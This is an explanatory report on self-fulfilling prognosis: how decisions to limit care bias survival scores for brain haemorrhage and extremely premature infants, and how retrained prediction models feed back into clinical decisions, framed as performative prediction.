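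A more basic problem is that each rate reflects the care the patients received, including any decision to limit it. Suppose 40% of the patients with a given total would die even with full treatment. If doctors limit care for half of all patients with that total, regardless of their chances, and those patients all die, the recorded death rate is 70%.

Witsch and colleagues call this problem "withdrawal of care bias". They say it arises when doctors withdraw care because they expect a poor outcome, but that there is no bias if the patient would have done badly anyway.

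Doctors' decisions can match the score even if they don't use it, because they still notice a coma, a large bleed and old age, which all add points to it. In a 2012 survey of 77 German neurological intensive care units, which Witsch and colleagues cite, only 10% of neurologists and 8% of neurosurgeons used the score routinely. At the University Hospital in Erlangen, Germany, Sembill and colleagues found that the score predicted early limits on care (AUC 0.88) better than it predicted death (0.80).

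### Do early limits cause deaths?

*Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (Becker et al., 2001) examined 87 patients with bleeds above the brainstem and cerebellum. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. When the researchers added withdrawal to a model of outcomes, no other variable predicted them. They concluded that the level of medical support affects the outcome more than anything else.

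The result does not establish this. Doctors decide to withdraw support partly because of the patient's coma and brain scan, and withdrawal nearly always leads to death. Once a model includes withdrawal, the coma and scan add little to its predictions, even if every patient whose support was withdrawn would have died with treatment. The study's survey of neurologists and neurosurgeons is more informative about their forecasts, which tended to be too pessimistic given what was known on arrival.

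Comparing hospitals avoids part of this difficulty, since patients with severe bleeds do not usually choose a hospital for its policy on life support. *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage* (Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues, 2015) summarizes a study led by Hemphill of 8,233 patients in 234 California hospitals. Patients were more likely to die in hospitals that wrote more orders not to resuscitate in the first 24 hours, even if they had no such order themselves. An order not to resuscitate should affect only what staff do when a patient's heart or breathing stops, so the finding suggests that these hospitals also treated patients less intensively in other ways.

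*Early Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders and Outcome After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* (Madhok, Vitt and colleagues, 2021), a later study of 9,958 patients in 180 California hospitals in 2013 and 2014, weakens that interpretation. Of the patients with an early do-not-resuscitate order, 54.2% died in hospital, compared with 16.0% of the others. A 10% increase in a hospital's use of early orders was associated with a 26% increase in the likelihood of death. But the relative risks of death were similar in hospitals with high and low use, so the researchers doubt that the orders still indicate less aggressive care in general.

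Zahuranec, Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early care limitations independently predict mortality after intracerebral hemorrhage*, had better information about each patient's injury. They identified 270 cases in Corpus Christi, Texas, and checked the charts for limits on care in the first 24 hours, including orders not to resuscitate. Doctors had set such limits for 34% of patients. After adjustment for the five items in the ICH score and for sex and ethnicity, these patients died at about twice the rate of the others over the first 30 days (hazard ratio 2.17, 95% confidence interval 1.38 to 3.41).

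Adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers measure. In Erlangen, the strongest predictor of an early limit on care was the loss of brainstem reflexes, such as the pupils' reaction to light. These reflexes were lost in 67% of patients with early limits and 8.5% of the others. The Texas study did not adjust for this loss, so worse injuries may explain some of the doubled death rate.

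### A score that is wrong in both directions

Early limits on care can also hide a score's errors. *Do-not-resuscitate orders and predictive models after intracerebral hemorrhage* (Zahuranec, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2010) tested the ICH score and two other models on 487 patients from Corpus Christi and San Francisco, 35% of whom had an early do-not-resuscitate order. The table gives deaths within 30 days.

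| Patients | Observed | ICH score | Cincinnati model | ICH grading scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.7% | 39.9% | 40.4% | 53.9% |
| With an early order | 83.5% | 64.8% | 57.2% | 77.8% |
| Without an early order | 20.8% | 26.6% | 31.4% | 41.1% |

For the whole group, the death rate predicted by the ICH score is off by less than 3 percentage points. The score predicts too few deaths among patients with an early order and too many among the rest, but the two errors nearly cancel out, so a hospital that checked only the overall rate would think the score worked well.

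The same pattern could appear even if the orders had no effect on survival, because doctors presumably write them for patients who look worse than their scores suggest, and those patients would die more often anyway. Separating the two explanations requires observing what happens when doctors postpone the orders.

### Five days of full treatment

Between 2009 and 2013, Morgenstern and colleagues enrolled 109 patients with a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 12 or less at five American hospitals. The plan was to avoid withdrawing care or issuing do-not-resuscitate orders for the first five days, but seven patients received an early order anyway. The 30-day mortality predicted from the patients' ICH scores was about 50%, but 22 patients (20.2%) died, a difference of 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.5 to 37.7).

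Many survivors kept improving between 30 and 90 days. The number who could at least walk without another person's help (mRS 0 to 3) rose from 16 to 32, while the number who were bedridden and needed constant care fell from 41 to 23. Another seven patients died. *Early care limitation after ICH in a population-based study* (Lambea-Gil, Camps-Renom and colleagues, 2026) cites the earlier study as evidence of better survival "without an increase in severe disability". The earlier study had no comparison group for disability, so it cannot show whether severe disability increased.

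The study also left out many of the sickest patients. Of 417 who were otherwise potentially eligible, 148 received an order not to resuscitate before day five and did not take part. Their median Glasgow Coma Scale score was 5, compared with 7 for those enrolled. Morgenstern and colleagues reply that they compared each patient with the death rate for the same ICH score, which gives some protection against this selection.

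That protection is limited. The median age was 73 among patients with early orders and 62 among enrolled patients, but the ICH score gives no points for either age. It also gives one point for a coma score of either 5 or 7. The researchers also needed a relative's consent and missed 51 patients because no family was available. Patients who died within hours were probably harder to enrol than those who survived, which would further lower the death rate among enrolled patients.

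The gap between predicted and actual deaths was even larger among patients who came directly to the study hospitals, with 53% predicted to die and about 20% dying. Transfers from other hospitals therefore do not explain the result, although transferred patients might have had better chances than their scores implied because they had to survive the journey. Selection and better treatment since the 1990s may account for much of the remaining gap. The study is still good evidence that the original death rates are far too high for patients whose doctors plan several days of full treatment.

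Survival also improved at a British hospital after it introduced a package of urgent treatments for brain haemorrhage. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, report that a fall in early do-not-resuscitate orders mediated the improvement. But treatment changed at the same time, so the effect of fewer orders is hard to isolate.

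### The max-ICH score

Sembill and colleagues used patients without early limits to build a new score. They started with 583 patients treated in Erlangen from 2007 to 2011. Doctors had withheld or withdrawn potentially life-sustaining treatment from 112 of them (19.2%) in the first 24 hours, and all of these patients died, most within two days. The researchers did not count a do-not-resuscitate order alone as a limit. They called the other 471 patients "maximally treated" and looked for predictors of their outcomes.

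The resulting max-ICH score predicts death or dependence (mRS 4 to 6) after 12 months. It relies partly on the NIH Stroke Scale, which grades problems such as weakness and loss of speech.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| NIH Stroke Scale | 0–6: none; 7–13: 1 point; 14–20: 2 points; 21 or more: 3 points |
| Age | Under 70: none; 70–74: 1 point; 75–79: 2 points; 80 or over: 3 points |
| Blood in the ventricles | 1 point |
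| Use of oral anticoagulants, which reduce clotting | 1 point |
| Bleed near the brain's surface (lobar) | 30 cm³ or more: 1 point |
| Bleed elsewhere in the brain | 10 cm³ or more: 1 point |

The 60-year-old man gets 4 points on the ICH score. If his NIH Stroke Scale score is at least 21 and he takes no anticoagulants, he gets 5 out of 10 on the max-ICH score. Erlangen had 23 fully treated patients like him, with an ICH score of at least 4 and a max-ICH score of 5 or less. Seven of them (30%) had a good outcome a year later, defined as mRS 0 to 3. His family might think differently about treatment if they heard this figure instead of being told that 97% of such patients die.

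Among all the maximally treated patients, the ICH score predicted that 29% would die in the short term, and 21% did. For those with a score of 4 or more, it predicted 97.3%, and 42.2% died. Witsch and colleagues say that conventional prognosis overestimated deaths by 45%, but that figure compares two observed death rates, not predicted deaths with actual ones. Above the score's best cutoff, 67% of all patients died, compared with 37% of the maximally treated patients, a rate 44.8% lower.

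The max-ICH score ranked treated patients by their outcome at 12 months better than the ICH score did, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.72. Some advantage was to be expected, because the max-ICH items and cutoffs were chosen using the same patients.

Sembill, Castello and colleagues (2021), in *Multicenter Validation of the max-ICH Score in Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, repeated the comparison with 4,677 patients from German hospitals and one American centre. Among patients without early limits on care, the max-ICH score had an AUC of 0.81 in Germany and 0.85 in the American centre, compared with 0.74 and 0.78 for the ICH score. The American result is the more independent test, because the German data included Erlangen patients from overlapping years.

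The validation study also weighed correct predictions of a poor outcome against false pessimistic ones. It used a threshold of 80%, at which one false pessimistic prediction cancels out four correct ones. The max-ICH score had a net 14.1 correct predictions per 100 patients, compared with 2.1 for the ICH score.

### Were the treated patients simply healthier?

The Erlangen patients with early limits on care were much sicker than those without. Their median Glasgow Coma Scale score was 4, compared with 13 for the others, and their bleeds were on average more than three times as large. Excluding them leaves a selected group, so a score built on that group may predict outcomes that are too good for patients like those excluded.

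Sembill and colleagues reply that they compared deaths among patients with similar ICH scores, as Morgenstern and colleagues did, but their comparison has the same weakness. They also reply that the max-ICH score did well in the whole Erlangen group, with an AUC of 0.85. But all 112 patients with early limits died, and most had severe injuries, so any reasonable measure of severity would rank them correctly. The AUC cannot show how many of these patients would have recovered with treatment.

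Matching gives a rough estimate of how the 112 patients with early limits might have fared with treatment. The researchers found similar treated patients for 69 of them. Of these treated patients, 35 survived and 13 (18.8%) had a good outcome after a year. The other 43 patients with early limits had no match and may have had worse chances. Nine of the 69 patients with early limits and a match had refused further treatment in an advance directive, so a better forecast might not have changed the decision.

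Selection could also distort the overall result. Among the treated patients, 214 of 471 (45%) had a good outcome. If none of the 112 would have done well with treatment, the rate for all 583 patients would be 37%. If 18.8% of the 112 would have, it would be 40%. So 45% is probably too optimistic for a new patient about whom nothing else is known. The max-ICH score takes severity into account and should be less misleading, but it was based on few severe cases, since only 45 of the treated patients had an ICH score of 4 or more.

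Early limits are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the old and new death rates either. If 42% of patients with a score of at least 4 die under full treatment, doctors would have had to limit care for about 95% of such patients to produce the recorded death rate of 97%. Small numbers, selection and better treatment probably account for some of the gap.

The max-ICH score still partly reflects doctors' decisions to limit care. Sembill and colleagues kept another 44 patients in the treated group even though their care was limited after the first day. If all 44 died within a year, they made up almost a third of the 142 deaths in that group. The main reasons for these later limits were growth of the bleed, the patient's presumed wishes, and deterioration or lack of improvement. The researchers say these patients did not affect the overall prognosis, but some of the deaths may have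 followed forecasts that were too pessimistic.

### When doctors reverse an early limit

Lambea-Gil and colleagues studied 1,821 patients in Catalonia, Spain, between 2020 and 2022. Doctors limited care for 355 (19.5%) in the first 24 hours and for another 102 by 72 hours. The study defined limits on care more broadly than the Erlangen study did, counting any decision not to escalate treatment, such as forgoing brain surgery.

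The best predictors of a first-day limit on care were age, anticoagulant use, the NIH Stroke Scale score, the volume of the bleed and blood in the ventricles. The max-ICH score uses the same variables. This overlap does not prove bias, because features that predict a bad outcome should also influence doctors. But a high max-ICH score can therefore identify patients whose care doctors will limit, even though the score's developers excluded such patients.

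Of the 355 patients with a limit on the first day, 39 (11%) had a good outcome three months later. Some of the forecasts behind these limits must have been too pessimistic, unless doctors had limited care for other reasons. By 72 hours, doctors had returned 105 of the 355 to active treatment, and this group had about 28 of the 39 good outcomes. That is 26.7% of the group, compared with 6.5% of the patients who survived the first day but whose limits remained.

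The two groups were similarly ill on arrival, but reversing the limits did not necessarily cause the whole difference between them. Doctors may have resumed treatment because a patient was improving. A patient also had to survive long enough for doctors to change their minds, and anyone who died on the second day counted among those whose limits remained.

None of the 102 patients with a later limit had a good outcome, and 92.2% died within three months. Lambea-Gil and colleagues think that decisions made after the first day match the patient's real prognosis better. This is plausible, since most of these patients had deteriorated by then. But the lack of good outcomes is weak evidence for their view, because limiting care makes a good outcome less likely. European and American guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 48 to 72 hours before making a prognosis.

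### Doctors' forecasts and machine learning

In a study at five American centres, doctors predicted outcomes at three months better than the ICH score did. Witsch and colleagues suggest that doctors consider more information, such as other illnesses and the patient's general appearance. The doctors' predictions may also have looked more accurate because doctors can influence decisions to limit care, which can make their predictions self-fulfilling.

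A machine-learning model can gain the same false advantage by learning to predict doctors' decisions. Witsch and colleagues describe a 2018 meta-analysis that found conventional scores better overall than machine-learning models, but it compared them mainly on discrimination and did not examine bias from withdrawal of care in depth.

To reduce that bias, Witsch and colleagues recommend deriving new scores from maximally treated patients. They also recommend that doctors collect the predictors again on day seven to forecast the outcome at 90 days, which is possible only for patients still alive on day seven.

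## Hospital policy and survival estimates for extremely premature infants

A full-term pregnancy lasts about 40 weeks. Infants born at 22 to 25 weeks typically weigh between 500 and 750 grams, and their lungs are too immature to keep them alive without help. The main decision for these infants is whether to start life support at all, whereas for patients with a brain haemorrhage, doctors normally start it and decide later whether to stop.

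*Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Rysavy, Li and colleagues, 2015) counts an infant as actively treated if staff provide at least one of the following after birth: help with breathing through a mask or a tube in the windpipe, surfactant (which keeps the lungs' air sacs open), feeding through a vein, adrenaline, or chest compressions. The alternative is comfort care, which aims only to prevent suffering. All 658 infants in the study who received no active treatment died within 24 hours. An earlier American study, *Intensive Care for Extreme Prematurity* (Tyson, Parikh and colleagues, 2008), found that infants who died without intensive care lived for two hours on average.

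### Two hospitals with equally good care

Suppose two hospitals each deliver 100 infants at 22 weeks, and 30% of the infants they treat survive. The first hospital treats 10 infants, of whom 3 survive. The second treats all 100, and 30 survive. Since untreated infants die,

$$\text{overall survival} = \text{share treated} \times \text{survival among treated infants}$$

which gives 3% at the first hospital and 30% at the second. The infants are equally strong and the staff equally skilled, but the overall rates differ tenfold.

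Parents at the first hospital who ask how many infants born at 22 weeks survive may hear that about 3% do. Many will then choose comfort care, and the rate will stay at about 3%. A model trained on all births at this hospital would also predict about 3% survival.

### Treatment rates at 24 American hospitals

Rysavy and colleagues studied 4,987 infants born before 27 weeks at 24 hospitals between April 2006 and March 2011. They left out infants with major malformations and measured survival at 18 to 22 months after the due date.

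| Week of birth | Infants treated | Treatment rate in the middle half of hospitals | Survival, all infants | Survival, treated infants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 79 of 357 (22.1%) | 7.7–100% | 5.1% | 23.1% |
| 23 | 542 of 755 (71.8%) | 52.5–96.5% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
| 24 | 1,119 of 1,152 (97.1%) | 95.2–100% | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| 25 | 1,257 of 1,262 (99.6%) | 100% | 72.0% | 72.3% |
| 26 | 1,330 of 1,332 (99.8%) | 100% | 81.4% | 81.6% |

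Four hospitals treated none of their infants born at 22 weeks, and at least a quarter of the hospitals treated all of theirs. The latter must have had few such births, since only 79 infants born at 22 weeks received treatment in total. After adjustment for characteristics such as birth weight and sex, the hospital of birth accounted for 71% of the variation in who received treatment at 22 weeks and 38% at 23 weeks.

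Infants born in the last two days of week 22 or 23 of gestation were also more likely to receive treatment than those born earlier in the same week. Estimates of gestational age are usually uncertain by at least five days, so some of these infants were probably no more mature than those who were counted as younger. Rysavy and colleagues suggest that doctors and families "round up" gestational age to the next week.

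To measure how much treatment rates affected survival, the researchers compared two models of infants born at 22 or 23 weeks. The hospital of birth accounted for 13% of the variation in survival in the first model and 3% in the second, which also included each hospital's treatment rate. By this measure, treatment rates explained 78% of the variation between hospitals in survival, 75% in survival without severe impairment, and 41% in survival without moderate or severe impairment. At 24 weeks they explained 22% of the variation between hospitals in survival, and at 25 and 26 weeks almost none.

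Treatment rates were bound to explain some of the variation, because every untreated infant died. The 78% also refers only to differences between hospitals, which were a small part of all the variation between infants. Even among hospitals that treated every infant born at 24 weeks, adjusted survival ranged from 42.4% to 69.9%, so an infant's chance of survival with treatment depends on the hospital.

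Rysavy and colleagues could not tell whether the treatment rates reflected hospital rules, staff attitudes or the wishes of local families. They warn that, whatever the cause, statistics from populations with many untreated infants can seem to justify withholding treatment from later infants, which they call a "self-fulfilling" prognosis.

In their data, all 129 infants born before 22 weeks died within 12 hours, but only two had received treatment. *Outcomes of infants born at 21 weeks* (2025) describes 22 infants born alive at that age. Staff tried to resuscitate 17, and 6 of them (35%) survived to leave hospital. This series is too small to give a reliable survival rate, and care had improved since 2011, but it shows that the earlier lack of survivors did not prove survival was biologically impossible.

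### Do hospitals treat only the strongest infants?

The survival rate among treated infants may make parents too optimistic. If doctors and parents chose treatment for the strongest infants, the others would have done worse with the same care. This selection happens before birth as well as in the delivery room, according to *Intensity of perinatal care, extreme prematurity and sensorimotor outcome*, which uses data from a French national study.

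The American data support this objection in part. At 23 weeks, 10.3% of untreated infants were small for their age, compared with 2.8% of treated infants. At 22 weeks the two groups were more alike, with median weights of 484 and 510 grams. The clearest difference at 22 weeks was in the use of steroids before birth, which help an infant's organs mature. The mothers of 27.8% of treated infants had received them, compared with 4.7% for untreated infants. Doctors who plan comfort care have little reason to give steroids, so this difference reflects the decision about treatment as well as the infant's condition.

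Tyson and colleagues report an even larger difference in Apgar scores, which rate a newborn's condition from signs such as breathing and heart rate. Five minutes after birth, 98% of the infants who never received intensive care had a score of 3 or less, compared with 15% of those who did. But staff had already been helping many of the second group breathe, so the scores cannot show how the groups would have compared with equal care.

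As with patients whose care was withdrawn, two opposite assumptions show how much selection could matter. One is that none of the untreated infants could have survived, and the other is that they would have done as well as the treated ones. In the study by Rysavy and colleagues, these assumptions give a survival rate of 5 to 23% at 22 weeks if every infant had received treatment, a range wide enough to make selection a serious problem. At 24 weeks, when nearly every infant did receive treatment, the range is 55 to 57%, so selection makes little difference.

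American hospitals have since begun to treat most infants born at 22 weeks. Nansi Boghossian of the University of South Carolina and colleagues studied 58,918 infants born at 22 to 25 weeks (*Greatest Increases in Treatment, Survival Seen at 22 Weeks in Periviable Births*, 2025). The table also shows the range that the two assumptions give for infants born at 22 weeks.

| Year | Share treated | Survival among treated infants | Possible survival if everyone had received treatment |
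|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 28.8% | 25.7% | 7–26% |
| 2023 | 78.6% | 41.0% | 32–41% |

The lowest possible figure for 2023 is higher than the highest possible figure for 2014. If hospitals had once treated only the strongest infants, extending treatment to weaker ones should have lowered survival among the treated. Survival rose instead, so better care must have outweighed any such effect. The figures cannot show how large that effect was.

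Some centres actively treat nearly every infant. *Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants*, a review, reports survival rates of 50 to 70% at single centres that do this, even at 22 weeks. Choosing whom to treat after birth cannot explain much of their success, because they leave few infants untreated. But these centres may be unusually skilled, and centres with good results are more likely to publish them. Some of their patients may also have come from elsewhere because the parents wanted treatment and the mother was well enough to travel. Survival at an ordinary hospital may therefore be lower.

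Comparing whole hospitals reduces selection bias, because the comparison does not depend on which infants each hospital chose to treat. *Intensity of perinatal care for extremely preterm babies and outcomes* reports that French infants born before 27 weeks survived more often at hospitals that provided more intensive care around birth. These hospitals may also have been better in other ways.

The uncertainty remains large where treatment is less common. *Geographic Variation in Active Perinatal Management and Outcomes for Extremely Preterm Infants* covers 1,285 infants born alive at 22 to 25 weeks in New South Wales, Australia, between 2011 and 2019. In the delivery room, 69.0% received at least breathing support, with the share ranging from 54.9% to 83.5% across health districts. One-year survival was 44.9% among all the infants and 64.4% among those treated.

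Survival rates also depend on when researchers start counting. Isayama, Norman and colleagues (2025), in *Outcomes of Preterm Infants Born at 22 to 23 Weeks' Gestation*, compared 11 neonatal networks but included only infants admitted to intensive care, which leaves out deaths in the delivery room. Aronsson, Holzmann and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in perinatal management and outcomes of extremely preterm infants*, started earlier, including every woman who arrived at a Stockholm hospital with a living fetus and gave birth at 22 to 25 weeks, even if the infant was stillborn. That starting point is closer to the situation of parents who have to decide about care before the birth.

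### The NICHD calculator

Many American doctors use a free online calculator from the National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) to begin the conversation with parents. Tyson and colleagues developed the first version from 4,446 infants born at 22 to 25 weeks in 19 centres between 1998 and 2003. It has five inputs: gestational age, birth weight, sex, whether the mother received steroids, and whether the birth is single or multiple.

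Being a girl, being a single birth, weighing 100 grams more or having a mother who received steroids each improved an infant's chances about as much as an extra week in the womb. Midway between 24 and 25 weeks, the estimated risk of death or profound impairment was 33% for a 750-gram girl who was a single birth and whose mother received steroids, and 87% for a 525-gram twin boy whose mother did not. A hospital that decides by gestational age alone would treat these two infants alike.

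Tyson and colleagues fitted the model only to the 3,702 infants who had received mechanical ventilation, reasoning that including deaths among untreated infants would lead them to underestimate the benefit of intensive care. They also calculated a "maximum potential" survival rate by assuming that untreated infants would have done as well as ventilated infants in the same risk group. They regarded this rate as an upper bound because the untreated infants tended to be smaller and sicker, and they placed the true rate somewhere between it and the observed rate.

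On that basis, they estimated that treating every infant born at 22 or 23 weeks would produce between 0 and 9 more survivors per 100 infants treated, at most 5 of them without profound impairment. It would also require at least 1,749 extra days in hospital. These figures were a reasonable argument against universal treatment at the time, but they describe care from 1998 to 2003, and survival with treatment has risen a great deal since.

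The 2020 update kept the five inputs and replaced the data with records of nearly 5,000 infants born between 2006 and 2012. According to NICHD's *About the Data*, researchers checked the results on 77,000 infants at hospitals in the Vermont Oxford Network. The update defines active treatment as any of the measures that Rysavy and colleagues listed, not only mechanical ventilation. It also shows how survival varies between hospitals, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, whereas users of the first version had to adjust for local results themselves. In the updated model, the hospital of birth contributed as much to the survival estimate as gestational age did.

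The current calculator gives one set of outcomes for treated infants and another for all infants. Parents considering treatment need the first set, because the second also depends on how often other families and doctors chose treatment. A counselling form from the doctors' group Neonatology Solutions (2020) has spaces for the average survival of treated infants and the range across hospitals.

NICHD also shows what happened to the infants in its data, grouped by the survival that the calculator predicts with treatment.

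| Predicted survival with treatment | Infants | Treated | Survivors among the treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 347 | 6 (2%) | 0 |
| 11–20% | 282 | 90 (32%) | 9 (10%) |
| 21–40% | 596 | 523 (88%) | 155 (30%) |
| 41–60% | 988 | 976 (99%) | 478 (49%) |
| 61–80% | 1,601 | 1,599 (over 99%) | 1,173 (73%) |
| Over 80% | 979 | 979 (100%) | 826 (84%) |

The predictions fit actual survival well in groups where hospitals treated most infants. Only six treated infants had a predicted chance of survival of 10% or less. None of them survived, but with so few cases the true survival rate could be as high as 46%. The calculator's lowest survival estimates, which are the most likely to lead a family to decline treatment, are extrapolated from infants with better prospects.

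The forecasts of disability have the same weakness. NICHD reports moderate to severe impairment in 78% of survivors whose predicted survival was 11 to 20%. Only nine treated infants in this range survived, so the 78% appears to be seven children out of nine.

If doctors use the calculator's factors to decide whom to treat, infants with several unfavourable factors will rarely receive treatment. More data of the same kind will not help, because the data for the next version will include as few treated infants of this kind as the last. According to *Perinatal practice in extreme premature delivery*, these factors "can be taken into account" under a Dutch guideline, although it makes no specific recommendations.

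The calculator is also out of date. Its data end in 2012, and survival among treated American infants born at 22 weeks rose from 25.7% to 41.0% between 2014 and 2023. NICHD warns users not to base a decision on the calculator alone.

### Machine-learning models

In *Developing and validating an explainable digital mortality prediction tool* (2025), Kwok, Chen and colleagues used records of 25,902 infants born at 23 to 27 weeks and admitted to neonatal units in England and Wales between 2010 and 2020. Of these infants, 21% died before discharge. They trained nine kinds of model, including neural networks and random forests, and tested them on infants born from 2018 onwards. The AUCs ranged from 0.718 to 0.757. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had an AUC of 0.746, because doctors know it and can interpret it easily.

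The data contain no infants who died before reaching a neonatal unit. A tool that estimates survival with treatment should leave out those who received only comfort care. But the data also lack infants who died in the delivery room despite attempts to save them, so the tool's estimates are too high for parents deciding before the birth. The error could be large for the weakest infants. In NICHD's data, 39 of the 90 treated infants with a predicted survival of 11 to 20% died on the day they were born.

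Withdrawal of life support instead lowers the survival estimates, because Kwok and colleagues count every death before discharge, including deaths after treatment stopped. The NICHD calculator has the same problem, because its figures for treated infants include those whose treatment later stopped. Training a model only on treated infants removes the effect of decisions not to start treatment, but decisions to stop it still affect the estimates.

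Kwok and colleagues also tested both versions of the NICHD calculator on the 2,577 infants in their test group who met its criteria. Each had an AUC of 0.700 and predicted too many deaths. For the 2020 version, the actual odds of death were about 30% lower than predicted. The calculator's older data and differences between the countries may explain part of this. The missing delivery-room deaths would also make its predictions look too high. The new tool also overestimated deaths in the regions with the lowest death rates and among infants of Black mothers.

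The online tool shows how the forecast would change with different care. In one example, a 600-gram boy born at 24 weeks has a 70% risk of death if his mother received no steroids and the hospital has no neonatal intensive care unit. With a full course of steroids and a unit on site, the risk falls to 45%. Some of this 25-point difference, which a user could easily take as the benefit of better care, may reflect everything else that a committed team does. Tyson and colleagues had warned that infants do better after steroids partly because obstetricians give them when they are committed to the best possible outcome.

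To judge whether the tool would be useful, Kwok and colleagues assumed that staff would give only comfort care to infants whose predicted risk of death was above a chosen threshold. They found a benefit at thresholds from 10% to 70%. At the lowest threshold, staff would withhold intensive care from infants with almost a 90% chance of survival, which no hospital is likely to do. The calculation also counts every correctly predicted death as a gain, including deaths that followed a decision to stop treatment. Kwok and colleagues want studies of how the tool affects decisions before anyone uses it in practice.

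Other recent models also start with infants already in hospital care. *Improving Prediction of Survival for Extremely Premature Infants* (2024) covers infants born at 23 to 29 weeks who were in intensive care. *Factors associated with survival of extremely preterm infants* (2026) presents a chart that predicts death in hospital from five variables. The chart is based on nine years of patients at one Chinese centre, 46.0% of whom died. Its developers suggest using it to support treatment decisions and allocate resources. If withdrawal of care precedes as large a share of deaths at this centre as in Guangdong, many of the deaths used to build the chart followed a decision to stop treatment.

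## How predictions and withdrawals reinforce each other

A model that has partly learned to predict withdrawal of care can lead doctors to withdraw care more often, and the resulting deaths enter the records that developers use to train the next version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) uses a model that predicts death as its standard example of a self-fulfilling loop.

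### One round of deployment

In the earlier example of 100 comatose patients with the same worrying test result, 20 continued treatment and 5 of them recovered. Another 8 would have recovered if their treatment had not been withdrawn, so the true chance of recovery with continued treatment is 13%. A model that counts every death as a poor outcome predicts 5%.

Suppose the hospital shows this forecast to its doctors, and they withdraw life support more readily. Of the next 100 patients with the test result, only 3 continue treatment and 1 recovers. The 100 patients are no sicker than the earlier ones, so 13 would have recovered if all had continued treatment. A model retrained on their records predicts a 1% chance of recovery.

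Suppose also that in each period the hospital admits 100 comatose patients without the test result and treats them all, and 80 recover. The model predicts an 80% chance of recovery for these patients, which is correct in both periods.

| | Before the model | With the 5% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the test result who continue treatment | 20 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Patients with the test result who recover | 5 | 1 |
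| Patients with the test result who would recover if all continued | 13 | 13 |
| Avoidable deaths | 8 | 12 |
| Recoveries among all 200 patients | 85 | 81 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.91 |

This model makes only two different predictions, so its AUC is easy to calculate. It is the average of two shares: the share of recovered patients who had the hopeful forecast, and the share of the other patients who had the pessimistic one. Before the model came into use, 80 of the 85 patients who recovered lacked the test result, and 95 of the 115 who did not recover had it. Afterwards the figures were 80 of 81 and 99 of 119:

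$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{85}+\frac{95}{115}\right)\approx 0.88 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80}{81}+\frac{99}{119}\right)\approx 0.91$$

The AUC rises because fewer patients recover despite the bad test result. If the hospital had treated all 200 patients, none would have died avoidably and the AUC would have been 0.84. If it had withdrawn life support from everyone with the bad result, 13 people would have died avoidably and the AUC would have been 0.92.

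The model also appears to make fewer false pessimistic predictions. Of the patients who recover, the share with a pessimistic forecast falls from 5 of 85 (5.9%) to 1 of 81 (1.2%). The true figure, among everyone who would have recovered with treatment, is 13 of 93 (14%) in both periods.

With a more complicated model, the true figure can get worse. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) describes work by Adam and colleagues, who found that false positives increase when people rely too heavily on a model and its developers then retrain it on the outcomes. This could happen, for example, when a model gives a test result the same weight at every age, as a simple logistic regression does. If doctors withdraw life support mainly from older patients with that result, the model will also become more pessimistic about younger patients with it, and doctors may then start to withdraw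 life support from them.

A calibration check would show a change, since the model predicted 5 recoveries and only 1 occurred. But the developers would probably conclude that the model's forecasts were too high. The usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data, which lowers the forecast to 1%. Combining the old and new records would give 6 recoveries in 200 patients, or 3%, so the forecast would fall more slowly.

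The example assumes how doctors respond to the forecast. If they ignored it, the next 100 patients would fare like the last 100, and the retrained model would again predict 5%.

### A hypothetical case with a fixed threshold

The loop can move faster when a hospital follows a strict rule. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this using a hypothetical example with invented figures. It involves extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

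In one example, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. ECMO takes a lot of resources and can cause serious complications, so doctors do not offer it to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. From 2020 to 2025, patients like this one do not receive it, and they die. The retrained model then predicts 0% survival for 2025 to 2030. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but nobody will see the benefit for these patients because they do not receive it.

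The forecast drops to 0% only if nobody in this group survives without ECMO. If 4% did, the new forecast would be 4%, and the rule would still exclude the group.

Balcarcel and colleagues also criticize the assumption behind such a rule, that patients with the worst prospects gain least from treatment. ECMO may be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but a different patient with an equally high risk of death may benefit from it. Clinicians cannot tell from a predicted survival of 9% how much of that chance depends on the treatment.

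### Retraining as a mathematical process

Machine learning researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, in which "I apologize" is a performative utterance because saying it performs the apology.

The standard theory of machine learning assumes that a model's data come from a fixed distribution. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model in use. They write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on its predictions, and they call $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution map. In the coma example, $\theta$ can be the forecast for patients with the test result, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$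 gives the share of these patients who recover when doctors see that forecast.

A loss function $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a single case $z$, for instance as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. At each step of retraining, developers choose the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model helped produce:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

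A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

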